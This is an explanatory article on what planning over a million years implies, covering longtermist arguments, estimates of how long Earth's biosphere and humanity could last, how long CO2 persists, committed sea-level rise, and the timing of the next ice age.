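# Planning for a Million Years: What Very Long Time Horizons Imply for Priorities on Earth Today

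## What it means to plan for a million years

Planning for a million years means considering the effects of present choices over roughly that period. Most public planning covers a few decades and rarely more than a century. Some philosophers, economists and scientists think people should judge at least their largest choices by their effects over the longer period, though they disagree about what this implies. The main concerns are usually stewardship, which means keeping Earth's climate, living species and resources in a state that can support later generations, and preventing disasters from which humanity could never recover.

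A million years is about 200 times as long as recorded history and several times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) puts recorded history at about 5,000 years and the age of the species at more than 200,000. At 25 years per generation, a million years is 40,000 generations.

### The usual meaning of sustainability

Most people meet the idea of duties to the future through the word "sustainable". Its standard meaning comes from a commission that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 1983 under the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. The commission's report, *Our Common Future* (World Commission on Environment and Development, 1987), defined sustainable development as development that serves people's needs now "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". It put the essential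 needs of the world's poor first, and it held that people can shift the limits on what the environment can supply, because those limits depend partly on technology and social organisation.

The commissioners never said how many future generations they meant, though they once wrote of sustaining progress "into the distant future". Their population projections were for 2025, and they calculated that a poor country would need at most 70 years to cut its poverty rate from 50 to 10 per cent. They also remarked that most decision makers of the day would be dead before the heavier effects of global warming and species loss arrived, while most young voters would still be alive. That is a horizon of one long lifetime, perhaps two, which is normal even among people who study the future for a living. A reviewer at the Institute for the Future describes the field's usual range as 10 to 20 years, with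 an occasional project that looks 50 or 100 years ahead.

Small annual losses and risks become large over a million years. A region that loses a thousandth of its remaining forest every year still has 95 per cent after 50 years, so a planner could reasonably give priority to other problems. But it has only 37 per cent after 1,000 years and practically none after 10,000. A disaster with a 1 in 100,000 chance of striking in any year has a 1 in 2,000 chance of striking within 50 years, but it is almost certain to strike within a million years unless someone lowers the odds.

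Many harms that are serious today matter little over a million years because they don't last. A recession matters a great deal to the people who live through it, but little across 40,000 generations unless it sets off something lasting. Pollution also matters little on this scale if the river runs clean again 30 years after the factory closes, but the extinction of a species is permanent. A planner with a very long horizon therefore cares most about persistence, or how long the effect of an action lasts before nature or later people undo it.

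Planning further ahead also makes it harder to know what later people will need. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) points out that a distant civilisation may not use today's natural resources at all, and that present ideas of economic production or quality of life may not apply to it. The Brundtland commissioners advised using up minerals and fossil fuels slowly enough that substitutes arrive first. That advice is workable over 50 years, because engineers can guess at the substitutes, but nobody can do so for the year 500,000. The commissioners also wrote that the use of non-renewable resources should "foreclose as few future options as possible". This rule suits very long horizons better, because a planner can follow it without knowing which options later people will want.

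### Who lengthened the horizon

Before the commission met, philosophers were already writing about duties to people not yet born. *The Futurity Problem*, by the political philosopher Gregory Kavka, appeared in a 1978 collection on obligations to future generations. Several writers later argued that reducing the risk of human extinction deserves priority because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Baum and colleagues trace this argument through the astronomer Carl Sagan in 1983, the philosopher Derek Parfit in 1984, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng in 1991 and Jason Matheny in 2007. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the concern to any catastrophe that does great and lasting harm to civilisation, and Nick Beckstead extended it to any action that improves humanity's long-run path.

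The political scientist Bruce Tonn brought the environment into this discussion. In *Distant futures and the environment*, Tonn (2002) assumed that a catastrophic die-off of species would take humanity with it, and concluded that people must prevent one. In *Futures sustainability*, Tonn (2007) proposed that sustainability should cover at least tens of thousands of years, and that governments should write plans for the next thousand. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, has long connected the study of sustainability with the study of catastrophic risk. In the 2019 paper on civilisation's trajectories, a team of 14 led by Baum sorted humanity's possible paths into four kinds: carrying on much as now, suffering a catastrophe, changing radically through technology, and spreading beyond Earth.

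The astrophysicist Adam Frank and the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan came to the question from the study of life on other planets. In *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* (2013), they asked how long, on average, a species survives once it starts using energy on an industrial scale. This is the average we would get if we could rerun Earth's history many times and count only the runs that produced such a species. They calculated that even if only one habitable planet in a million billion ever produced one, at least a thousand would have arisen within what they count as the local part of the universe. Nobody has observed any of them, so the average remains unknown. Still, the exercise lets us see the present as a period that any technological species might have to get through.

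William MacAskill, Greaves's co-author, made the case to general readers in *What We Owe The Future* (2022), subtitled "A Million-Year View". Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) edited *Essays on Longtermism*, a large academic volume with chapters by supporters and critics from philosophy, economics, law, psychology and other fields. They contrast older appeals to think ahead, which concerned decades or perhaps a century, with the new question of whether the right choice today could depend on its effects thousands or even millions of years from now.

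### The argument and the terms it needs

Most of this work relies on some version of a single argument, which runs in five steps:

1. Humanity's future could be very long.
2. Some choices that people make now have effects that last through much of that future.
3. The people who live later count.
4. So those choices deserve priority.
5. So people today should accept some sacrifice in order to make them well.

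Each link can fail, and one failure is enough to stop the argument before its conclusion.

The length of the future matters because of how many people could live in it. In one scenario that Greaves and MacAskill use, humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion lives in each century. That makes 100 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>) lives, more than 10,000 for every person alive today. No one knows whether this will happen, so Greaves and MacAskill use expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people has the same expected value as saving 100 people for certain.

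If 10<sup>14</sup> lives lie ahead, an action that cuts the risk of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10<sup>-8</sup>, is worth a million lives in expectation. If a planner counts only the next century and its 10 billion lives, the same action is worth 100 lives. The longer horizon makes the value 10,000 times larger. Anyone who doubts that humanity would otherwise last the full million years should use a smaller number of future lives.

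Most of what people do leaves no trace after a few centuries, so the expected differences between one choice and another may fade to nothing. Greaves and MacAskill call this the "washing-out hypothesis" and agree that it holds for some decisions. They argue that it fails where people can change the odds of the world settling into a condition that tends to last. Extinction is their clearest case, since there is next to no chance that humanity would evolve a second time. It is also the clearest case of an existential catastrophe, which is any loss that permanently destroys most of humanity's future possibilities. The term also covers a collapse after which the survivors could never rebuild, but not a war that killed a billion people if the world recovered from it.

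The claim that later people count sounds like the safest of the five. MacAskill's illustration, which comes from Parfit, is a hiker who leaves broken glass on a path. If a child will cut herself on it, it makes no difference whether that happens next week or in a hundred years. (Economists often count a later harm for slightly less each year, but whether to do so is a separate dispute.) The philosopher Michael Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, objects that the hiker's child will exist whatever the hiker does, whereas nearly everyone in the far future may or may not exist, depending on what people do now.

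Philosophers disagree about how to treat people who may never exist. On the total view, adding good lives makes the world better, so extinction would lose the value of all future lives. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist in any case. If everyone alive freely decided to have no children and humanity quietly died out, this would be an immense loss on the total view, but it might be no loss on a person-affecting view, because the people who were never born would not exist to be worse off. Jan Narveson summed up the idea behind the person-affecting view by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

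The choice between these views affects care of the planet as well as extinction. As Plant explains, a large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, and so changes who exists later. People living on a badly overheated Earth in the year 5000 would never have existed under a cleaner energy policy, so if their lives are worth living, the dirtier policy was not worse for them. Few people accept that the overheating therefore doesn't matter, and philosophers call this puzzle the non-identity problem. The total view, which MacAskill defends in about four pages, avoids the problem by comparing how good the two worlds are, regardless of whom each is good for. But it has unwelcome implications of its own, and Plant reports that many philosophers still regard it as a non-starter.

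Even if all this is true, it does not follow that the far future deserves priority. Plant parodies the inference by noting that philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and their lives could go better, yet no one concludes that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. The missing step is a comparison with what the same money or effort would achieve elsewhere. People who think that helping the far future compares well hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is among the main moral priorities today. A foundation acts on this view when it spends part of its budget on preventing extinction-level pandemics, partly for the sake of people who might live 100,000 years from now, and the rest on clinics.

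Strong longtermism is the bolder view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices today. Greaves and MacAskill define the far future as everything after some surprisingly distant date, say a century from now. They claim that in the most important decisions, every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. These decisions are how a society or an individual should spend money with no restriction on the cause, and which career a person should choose. For comparison, they use malaria bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. A strong longtermist holds that some other way of spending that $100 does many times more good in expectation.

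Their own figures show how much this depends on the assumed size of the future. With 10<sup>14</sup> lives to come, they estimate that $100 spent on preparing for pandemics yields 0.02 extra lives, slightly fewer than the nets save, and that $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids yields far fewer still. Only their estimate for reducing the risks of artificial superintelligence exceeds the figure for the nets, at the equivalent of 100 lives, and they concede that no hard quantitative evidence guides estimates of that kind. Pandemic preparation and asteroid detection overtake the nets only if the future is assumed to be much larger, which means giving some weight to humanity settling space or to conscious machines. A million years on Earth is therefore enough to make the far future a serious consideration, but much less clearly enough to make it the dominant one. Accepting strong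 longtermism for a few major decisions also doesn't require accepting it for the rest. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, a chapter of the 2025 volume, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments support only a minimal form. They leave open whether far-future effects settle the value of our options in nearly every choice.

Whether a policy deserves priority and whether people must make sacrifices for it are separate questions. Greaves and MacAskill distinguish claims about which option is best from claims about what people ought to do, and someone can agree that a policy would do the most good while denying a duty to make whatever sacrifice it requires. Often no sacrifice is needed. Plant observes that people already have reasons to prevent pandemics and wars, whatever they think of the far future. If a programme against pandemics costs $10 billion and brings people alive today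 benefits worth $12 billion, they lose nothing overall by funding it. If it costs $20 billion, the $8 billion shortfall is a sacrifice that only the benefits to later people can justify.

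## Choosing the horizon: how long Earth and its people could last

The furthest horizon anyone has an obvious reason to choose is the date when Earth stops supporting people. Since the early 1980s, Earth scientists have estimated that this will happen in about 100 million to nearly 2 billion years. Their estimates depend on whether they study the limits for mammals, oxygen or plants, and on assumptions about how fast rock wears away. Most of the work concerns plants, because nearly all other large life on land depends on them.

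### How a brighter Sun ends life on land

The Sun brightens as it ages because fusion makes its core denser, which in turn speeds up fusion. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, use a formula in which the Sun's brightness *t* billion years from now is 1 / (1 − 0.38*t* / 4.55) times its brightness today. The formula gives 9 per cent more sunlight in a billion years, but less than a hundredth of one per cent more in a million.

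Earth has a slow thermostat that offsets the warming. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, some of which dissolves in rain. The rain reacts with silicate rocks, and rivers carry the products to the sea, where small organisms build shells from them. The shells sink, and the moving seafloor carries them down into the mantle, where heat and pressure turn them back into silicate rock and free the carbon dioxide for volcanoes to release again. Rain weathers rock faster in a warm climate, so carbon dioxide leaves the air faster when Earth is hotter, and the weaker greenhouse effect cools the planet. This cooling takes around half a million years.

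As the Sun keeps brightening, the weathering thermostat will stop keeping Earth habitable for plants. If weathering responds strongly to heat, it will remove so much carbon dioxide from the air that plants starve, and if it responds weakly, enough carbon dioxide will remain for the temperature to rise until plants overheat.

In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that plants would survive only another 100 million years. They assumed that plants need at least 150 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in the air, which now holds more than 400. That minimum is roughly right for C3 plants, the group that includes most trees and crops. But Ken Caldeira and James Kasting pointed out in 1992 that C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves and can live on about 10 ppm. They estimated that plants had 0.9 billion years left, and "about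 a billion" became the usual figure. *White Paper on Phototrophic Biosignatures*, a survey of research needs from July 2026, still quotes it.

### Why the estimate has nearly doubled

Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argue that the older work was too pessimistic about both rock and plants. In their model the rate of weathering, *W*, follows this equation:

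W / W<sub>0</sub> = e<sup>(T − T<sub>0</sub>) / T<sub>e</sub></sup> × (C / C<sub>0</sub>)<sup>β</sup>

Here *T* is the temperature, *C* is the carbon dioxide in the soil, and the zeros mark their preindustrial values. Weathering increases by a factor of about 2.7 for every T<sub>e</sub> degrees of warming, so a large T<sub>e</sub> means warming has little effect. The exponent β sets how strongly carbon dioxide affects weathering.

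Over long periods weathering has to remove as much carbon dioxide as volcanoes release. If warming speeds weathering up, carbon dioxide must fall until the two balance again. How far it falls depends on how strongly weathering responds to temperature (set by T<sub>e</sub>) and to soil carbon dioxide (set by β). With the values that Caldeira and Kasting used (T<sub>e</sub> of 13.7 and β of 0.25), 10 degrees of warming means soil carbon dioxide has to fall to about 5 per cent of its starting level. With values that fit newer evidence about past climates (31 and 0.41), it has to fall only to about 45 per cent. Most of the disagreement about when plants starve comes from the values chosen for T<sub>e</sub> and β.

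Plants also slow the fall in carbon dioxide that would starve them. Their roots release carbon dioxide into the soil, which speeds up weathering. When plants grow less, the soil holds less of the gas, weathering slows, and carbon dioxide from volcanoes builds up in the air again. In the simulation with the newer values, C3 plants die out after 0.8 billion years. Carbon dioxide then stops falling at about 1.1 billion years and rises for a time, and C4 plants survive until they overheat at 1.8 billion years.

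The answer also depends on what plants can tolerate. Graham and his co-authors assume C4 plants can survive on 2.9 ppm of CO2, which by itself raises the Caldeira and Kasting estimate from 0.9 to 1.3 billion years. They also raise the heat limit from 50°C to 65°C, on weaker evidence from a grass that grows in geothermal soil. The grass stayed healthy through weeks of daily ten-hour exposure at 65°C, provided it hosted a particular fungus infected with a particular virus.

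With weak heat dependence, plants last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years. With the strongest dependence Graham and colleagues tested, plants last only about half a billion years. The researchers think overheating is more likely to end plant life, but one recent study of clays points to strong heat dependence, and they accept that they cannot rule out starvation.

That model counted weathering only on land. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) adds the reaction between seawater and rock on the ocean floor, which also takes up carbon. If seafloor weathering responds strongly to heat, plants starve about 300 million years sooner, around 1.5 billion years from now. If it responds weakly, the date barely changes.

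They then let volcanic output vary at random, while keeping the strong seafloor effect. Fewer than 1 per cent of the simulated Earths lost their plants within 800 million years when the variation was modest, but 84 per cent did with the largest variation they tried. Variation as large as that of the past billion years falls between these, and for that case they say only that plants have a less than 50 per cent chance of dying out within a billion years. This is a much weaker claim than the "unlikely" in their title.

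Haqq-Misra and Wolf came at the question with a better climate model. Earlier studies had mostly treated Earth as a single point or a set of latitude bands. They ran a three-dimensional model, with winds, clouds and ice, 29 times at different levels of sunlight and carbon dioxide, and found that the simpler models had exaggerated the warming. They did not simulate the rock cycle. Instead they took the two extreme cases:

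- **Strong weathering** holds the temperature at today's 15°C while carbon dioxide falls. It reaches 10 ppm after 1.35 billion years and 1 ppm after 1.84 billion.
- **Weak weathering** holds carbon dioxide at 400 ppm while the temperature rises. It passes 50°C after 1.68 billion years and 65°C after 1.87 billion.

The 1.84-billion-year figure assumes that plants can live on 1 ppm of carbon dioxide. Haqq-Misra and Wolf suggest that cacti, agaves and similar plants might manage this, since some of them reuse the carbon dioxide they breathe out. Half a billion years of their range depends on this limit, which they call tentative and want tested in the laboratory. They also point to a rival three-dimensional model in which the oceans begin to boil away after only about 1.1 billion years.

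### People may have less time than plants

Kazumi Ozaki and Christopher Reinhard estimate in *The future lifespan of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (2021) that atmospheric oxygen will stay above 1 per cent of its present level for another 1.08 billion years, give or take 0.14 billion. People would suffocate long before it fell that low.

The movement of the continents may set an earlier limit. In about 250 million years, Europe, Asia and Africa should merge with the Americas. Up to 92 per cent of Earth could then be uninhabitable to mammals, according to Scientific American's *Pangaea Ultima, the Next Supercontinent, May Doom Mammals to Far-Future Extinction*. The underlying study, *Climate extremes likely to drive land mammal extinction during next supercontinent assembly*, concludes that a Sun about 2.5 per cent brighter, carbon dioxide of 410 to 816 ppm and vast interiors far from any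 sea would together probably cause a mass extinction of mammals.

Even 250 million years is 250 times the million-year horizon, so someone planning over a million years can ignore the Sun. However, Zhu and colleagues mention research suggesting that in a warmer climate weathering might slow as temperature rises. The thermostat would then amplify disturbances, and carbon dioxide could reach uninhabitable levels within a few million years at most. Nobody has shown that Earth is near such a state.

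All these dates assume that nobody intervenes. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) describes an intervention in which engineers would hang a sunshade between Earth and the Sun, float fusion reactors in Jupiter's atmosphere, and beam the reactors' output to Earth as artificial sunlight. To keep the swelling Sun from engulfing Earth, they would also fire a stream of oxygen from Jupiter past the planet for 100 million years, and the stream's gravity would pull Earth into a wider orbit.

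Replacing sunlight takes 5.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules a year, thousands of times humanity's current energy production. The giant planets hold about 4.9 × 10<sup>40</sup> joules of suitable fuel, enough for 9.1 quadrillion years (9.1 × 10<sup>15</sup>). If the sunshade failed, life on Earth would die within hours, so Harry wants a spare kept on the Moon. The calculation assumes that people can maintain the machinery indefinitely and that their yearly chance of destroying themselves is close to zero. It is useful mainly for showing that physics sets no firm end date. Whether anyone would keep such a system running for even 10,000 years depends on institutions, which the calculation doesn't cover.

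### What the lifespans of other mammals show

Another way to choose a horizon is to ask how long species like ours usually last. The ecologist Robert May (2012), in *Q&A*, reproduces estimates from the fossil record that give mammal species an average of about 1 million years, or 1 to 2 million for those of the past 66 million years. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* gives 2.3 million years for North American mammals, based on more than 3,000 fossil species. A million years is therefore roughly the average lifespan of a mammal species, or somewhat less.

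The fossil record fits a roughly constant risk of extinction each year. Under a constant risk, a species that has lasted 300,000 years can expect as much time ahead of it as a new one. Subtracting the 200,000 or 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has already existed from a million, to conclude that we have 700,000 or 800,000 left, would be right if species aged as animals do.

The averages also combine species that died out with species that changed until palaeontologists gave their descendants a new name, as happened repeatedly between the early *Eohippus* and the modern horse. May calls the second kind of ending pseudo-extinction. If people evolved into something else over half a million years, the fossil record would show the end of *Homo sapiens*, but there would still be descendants to care about. Tonn deliberately uses the name *Homo sapiens* to include any successors.

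Humanity's own record is more informative than the mammal average. If natural hazards had carried a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping people out each year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been about one in a million. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, it would have been one in ten. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, conclude that the yearly risk from nature is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the probable ceiling to 1 in 870,000.

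Only survivors can do this calculation, so a species that had faced high risk and been lucky could also arrive at a low estimate of its risk. The three tested how much this matters by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of science. In their simplest model, the ceilings rise by less than a factor of two, because a species living under high risk would have had to become scientific quickly and so would have only a short history. The method fails only if science needs a long and nearly fixed time to appear, which they find implausible.

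None of this covers dangers that people create. Earlier humans never faced nuclear war or engineered diseases, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee against them. People also have advantages that no other mammal had, such as living on every continent and foreseeing some disasters. The fossil record makes a million-year future reasonable to consider, but we can't use it to estimate how likely one is.

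### Counting future lives

The number of future lives is the population multiplied by the number of years humanity lasts, divided by the length of a life. If Earth has 1 billion people at any one time for a billion years, and each lives to 100, that makes 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> / 10<sup>2</sup>, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Over a million years, it makes 10<sup>13</sup>. The earlier figure of 10<sup>14</sup> lives for a million years is based on a population ten times as large.

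| Horizon | Generations of 25 years | Extra sunlight by the end | Lives with 1 billion people | Lives with 10 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 40 | almost none | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| 1 million years | 40,000 | 0.008 per cent | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| 1 billion years | 40 million | 9 per cent | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> |

The population estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but extending the horizon from a thousand years to a billion multiplies the total by a million. With a population of 1 billion, the thousand-year total is hardly more than the number of people alive today. These totals assume humanity lasts the whole period, so the expected number is smaller, by an amount that depends on the chance of surviving that long.

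### A thousand, a million or a billion years

Tonn makes the best-developed case for the shortest of these horizons. Oil supplies may be manageable for 10 years but gone within 1,000, and rising seas that do modest damage in 50 years would eventually cover large parts of Bangladesh. A longer horizon makes action on such slow losses look more urgent. It also makes slow projects look worth starting, since a technology that nobody can build in 20 years may be achievable in 500. Tonn thinks industrial society has at best about 1,000 years to stop depending on nonrenewable fuels, or it will collapse.

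Tonn's thousand-year plan would have 14 linked parts, including protecting species, steering settlement towards places that can support it, managing greenhouse gases and fresh water, guarding against asteroids and preserving scientific knowledge. Spending would rise whenever the risk of human extinction went above an agreed level (Tonn's example is one in 10 billion). That threshold looks unworkable because nobody could tell whether the world had met it. Even if it is a yearly risk, it is more than 10,000 times smaller than the lowest upper limit on extinction risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues get from 2 million years of survival.

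Nobody has a proven way to plan in detail over 1,000 years. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, note that the usual methods for studying the future cover years to decades. They built ten scenarios for the next 1,000 years, without assigning them probabilities. Three are stable without growth, two stabilize after a collapse, one swings between growth and collapse, and four keep growing. Expectations can also become outdated quickly. In 2007 Tonn wrote that people could not defend Earth against an asteroid and would not be able to any time soon, but engineers have since deflected one, as Harry notes.

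A planning horizon should therefore be separate from a horizon for moral concern. The planning horizon is how far ahead people schedule work and try to foresee conditions. The horizon for moral concern is how far ahead effects still matter to a decision. A government can budget and schedule a search for dangerous asteroids for only 30 years, yet count people living 900,000 years from now among its reasons for searching. Tonn's plan similarly covers 1,000 years, but its purpose is to keep life on Earth going until it has a home beyond the solar system, which Tonn thinks could take hundreds of thousands of years.

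A thousand years is already an ambitious horizon for planning, but it is too short as a limit on concern because it ignores any harm that begins in the year 1,001. A million years avoids most of that problem and requires no assumptions about sunshades or supercontinents. It is also about as far ahead as anyone can say much about people on Earth from the evidence. It isn't a moral boundary, since people born after it matter just as much.

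Extending the horizon from a million years to a billion adds few new reasons to act, but it changes the balance between preventing extinction and everything else. Extinction counts 1,000 times as much over the longer horizon, while a harm that fades after 100,000 years counts the same. Anyone who chooses the longer horizon should have a reason for wanting that change.

### A horizon picked for its answer

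Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million. The same money spent on malaria nets, at $4,000 a life, saves 250,000 people. With 1 billion people alive at a time, the programme is worth 100 lives over 1,000 years, 100,000 over a million years and 100 million over a billion years. The nets are far better over 1,000 years and 2.5 times better over a million, but the programme is 400 times better over a billion. Over Harry's 9.1 quadrillion years, it would be worth about 900 trillion lives, though the programme and the danger are the same.

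People who already favour a project can find a horizon that supports it, and an official who would rather not pay for a sea wall can assess it over 20 years. Even Tonn's choice of 1,000 years is open to some suspicion. Part of the case for it is that it is "long enough to drive home the point" that people will be living on Earth for a very long time, which is a reason to use the number to persuade people but not to use it in a calculation.

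The best protection is to set the horizon and write down the reason for it before working out what any project is worth, then show the result for at least one shorter and one longer period. In the example above, the programme beats the nets only if the horizon is longer than about 2.5 million years or the population is at least two and a half times larger.

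## Finding which present choices have lasting effects

A planner who has settled on a million years has to find the few present choices whose effects last anything like that long. Three questions help:

1. How long will the effect last if nobody interferes?
2. Could nature or later people undo it sooner?
3. Would it have happened anyway?

MacAskill proposes a similar test in *What We Owe The Future*, rating a state of affairs by how good or bad it is at any one time, how long it lasts, and whether it would have come about anyway.

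Suppose a government is deciding whether to dam a valley. The reservoir would drown some farmland, but it would fill with silt within 300 years, and people could then farm the valley again. The valley also holds the world's only population of a freshwater snail, which might otherwise last another million years. Even without the dam, upstream pollution has a 40 per cent chance of wiping out the snail within decades. If the government builds the dam, biologists have a 10 per cent chance of keeping a captive population alive. The expected loss from building it is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 × 1,000,000, or 540,000 years of the snail's existence. That is far longer than the reservoir would last, but only about half the million years a planner would estimate by ignoring the pollution and the chance of captive breeding.

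### Why some carbon dioxide stays in the air

When people burn coal, oil or gas, plants and the surface of the sea soon take up part of the carbon dioxide. The sea absorbs it because the gas reacts with carbonate dissolved in seawater. Each tonne absorbed leaves less carbonate for the next, so uptake slows and some of the gas stays in the air. Over thousands of years, the carbon-rich water reaches the seabed and dissolves old shells, which replenishes the carbonate and lets the sea absorb more. Rain removes the rest by weathering silicate rock, a slow process that regulates Earth's temperature and will also determine how long plants survive.

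Kaufhold, Willeit and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the lifetime of anthropogenic CO2*, simulated the removal of carbon dioxide from the air over 100,000 years. They tested total emissions of up to 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, slightly more than conventional fossil fuel reserves contain. (A tonne of carbon makes 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.) Three quarters of the added gas left the air within 197 to 1,820 years of the peak, and larger emissions took longer. About 4.3 per cent remained after 100,000 years. They estimated that rock weathering takes 80,000 to 105,000 years to remove about 63 per cent of what faster processes leave behind. At that pace, 99 per cent of the leftover gas would be gone after roughly 370,000 to 480,000 years.

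*Reduced-complexity model for the impact of anthropogenic CO2 emissions on future glacial cycles* (Talento and Ganopolski, 2021) uses a much simpler model that can run for a million years, and takes the decay of carbon dioxide from a different Earth model. Its figures are similar, with about 5 per cent of the added gas remaining after 100,000 years. If people emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon in all, the excess takes 500,000 years to fall below 1 per cent.

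Releasing 500 billion tonnes of carbon at once would add about 235 ppm of carbon dioxide to the air, and the five per cent left after 100,000 years would be about 12 ppm. Even after a release of 3,000 billion tonnes, Talento and Ganopolski expect the world to be only 0.5°C warmer in half a million years than it was before industrialization, which is less warming than people have already caused. Very distant generations would feel most of the effect indirectly, through changes in ice.

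The amount of carbon dioxide left in the air in the distant future depends almost entirely on how much carbon people emit in total, and hardly at all on when they emit it. A tax that delays the burning of a coal seam from 2030 to 2080 therefore makes almost no difference to people in the year 50,000, while an alternative fuel so cheap that nobody ever burns the seam makes a considerable one. Delay helps over the long run mainly if such an alternative arrives in the meantime.

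### Seas that keep rising

Ice sheets and the deep ocean warm slowly, so sea level keeps rising long after emissions stop. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded that many such changes are "irreversible for centuries to millennia" (highlighted by the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, 2021).

If warming stops at 1.5°C, the sea could rise by about 2.3 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years and by 6 to 7 metres over 10,000, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Science Behind Sea Level Rise*. At 2°C, it could rise by about 2 to 6 metres over 2,000 years and 8 to 13 metres over 10,000. Antarctica alone could add up to 6 metres over thousands of years even with low emissions, and 40 metres with high emissions, according to the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *High Emissions May Result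 in 40m Committed Sea-level Rise from Antarctica* (2024).

Emissions over the next few decades will partly determine sea level centuries from now. *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments* (2025) estimates that, under current policies, emissions between 2020 and 2050 will add 0.3 metres to sea level by 2300. If current policies continue until 2090, the increase grows to 0.8 metres. Very strict emissions cuts could avoid 0.6 metres of that.

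Removing the carbon dioxide later may not bring the ice back. An ice sheet's height keeps its surface cold, so once it has melted, the climate has to become colder than it was before for the ice to return. Kaufhold's team, whose study is described next, simulated the next 200,000 years with ice sheets that could grow and shrink. In the simulations, emissions above 1,000 billion tonnes melted Greenland's ice sheet early on, and in two scenarios it had still not regrown when conditions elsewhere were right for a new ice age.

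### When the next ice age would come

For the past 800,000 years, ice ages have come about every 100,000 years. An ice age begins when northern summers are too cool to melt all the winter snow, which then builds up into ice sheets. Three slow changes in Earth's orbit control how cool the summers get. The planet's tilt rises and falls over about 41,000 years. A wobble with a cycle of about 21,000 years determines whether northern summer falls when Earth is near the Sun or far from it. The orbit also becomes more and less stretched in cycles of about 100,000 and 400,000 years. The wobble has little effect on summers when the orbit is nearly circular, as it is now.

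Carbon dioxide changes how cool a summer has to be. Kaufhold, Willeit and colleagues (2025), in *Timing of a future glaciation in view of anthropogenic climate change*, use a formula for the level below which ice sheets start to grow:

C<sub>crit</sub> = 280 × e<sup>(465 − S) / 75</sup>

Here *S* is the strongest summer sunlight at 65 degrees north, in watts per square metre. When *S* is lower, ice can start growing at a higher level of carbon dioxide. Today that threshold is about 235 ppm. The air held about 280 ppm before industry and holds about 420 ppm now, so no ice age is near. The threshold rises to 325 ppm about 170,000 years from now, when *S* reaches its lowest value of the next 200,000 years.

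Both research groups estimate that the next ice age would naturally begin about 50,000 years from now, but they disagree about how emissions affect that date.

| Total carbon emitted | Start of the next ice age: Kaufhold and colleagues | Start of the next ice age: Talento and Ganopolski |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 50,000 years from now | about 50,000 years from now |
| 500 billion tonnes | about 50,000 | highly unlikely within 120,000 |
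| 1,000 billion tonnes | about 100,000 | very unlikely within 500,000 |
| 3,000 billion tonnes | about 170,000 | 600,000 or later |

Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about volcanoes and rock weathering. Talento and Ganopolski assume that volcanic emissions of carbon dioxide and its removal by weathering were in balance just before industry, so carbon dioxide eventually returns to about 280 ppm and stays near it. Kaufhold and colleagues argue that this assumption cannot be right over long periods. Rock weathers more slowly in the cold, and most of the past million years was colder than the recent past, yet carbon dioxide showed no overall trend. They conclude that volcanic emissions must have matched the slower average rate of weathering, and so set them about 20 per cent lower. In their model, carbon dioxide then drifts down by itself to about 220 ppm over 200,000 years, which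 brings the next glaciation sooner.

Their argument for the drift is the better one because it explains why carbon dioxide was stable before, and because Talento and Ganopolski call their own assumption of balance a very strong one that they made for lack of a practical alternative. But nobody has measured volcanic output or weathering well enough to settle which is right. When Kaufhold and colleagues assume balance in their model, the formula puts the natural start at about 126,000 years from now, and emissions of 500 billion tonnes delay it to about 170,000 years from now or later.

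It is unclear whether past emissions have already delayed the next ice age. Kaufhold and colleagues put the total so far at about 500 billion tonnes and conclude that this probably hasn't caused a delay. But Talento and Ganopolski cite an estimate of 660 billion tonnes by 2017, give or take 95, and Kaufhold and colleagues ran no case between 500 and 1,000 billion. If emissions follow a middling path, the total reaches 1,000 billion tonnes around 2070. It ends up close to today's in scenarios where people cut emissions hard and then remove carbon from the air.

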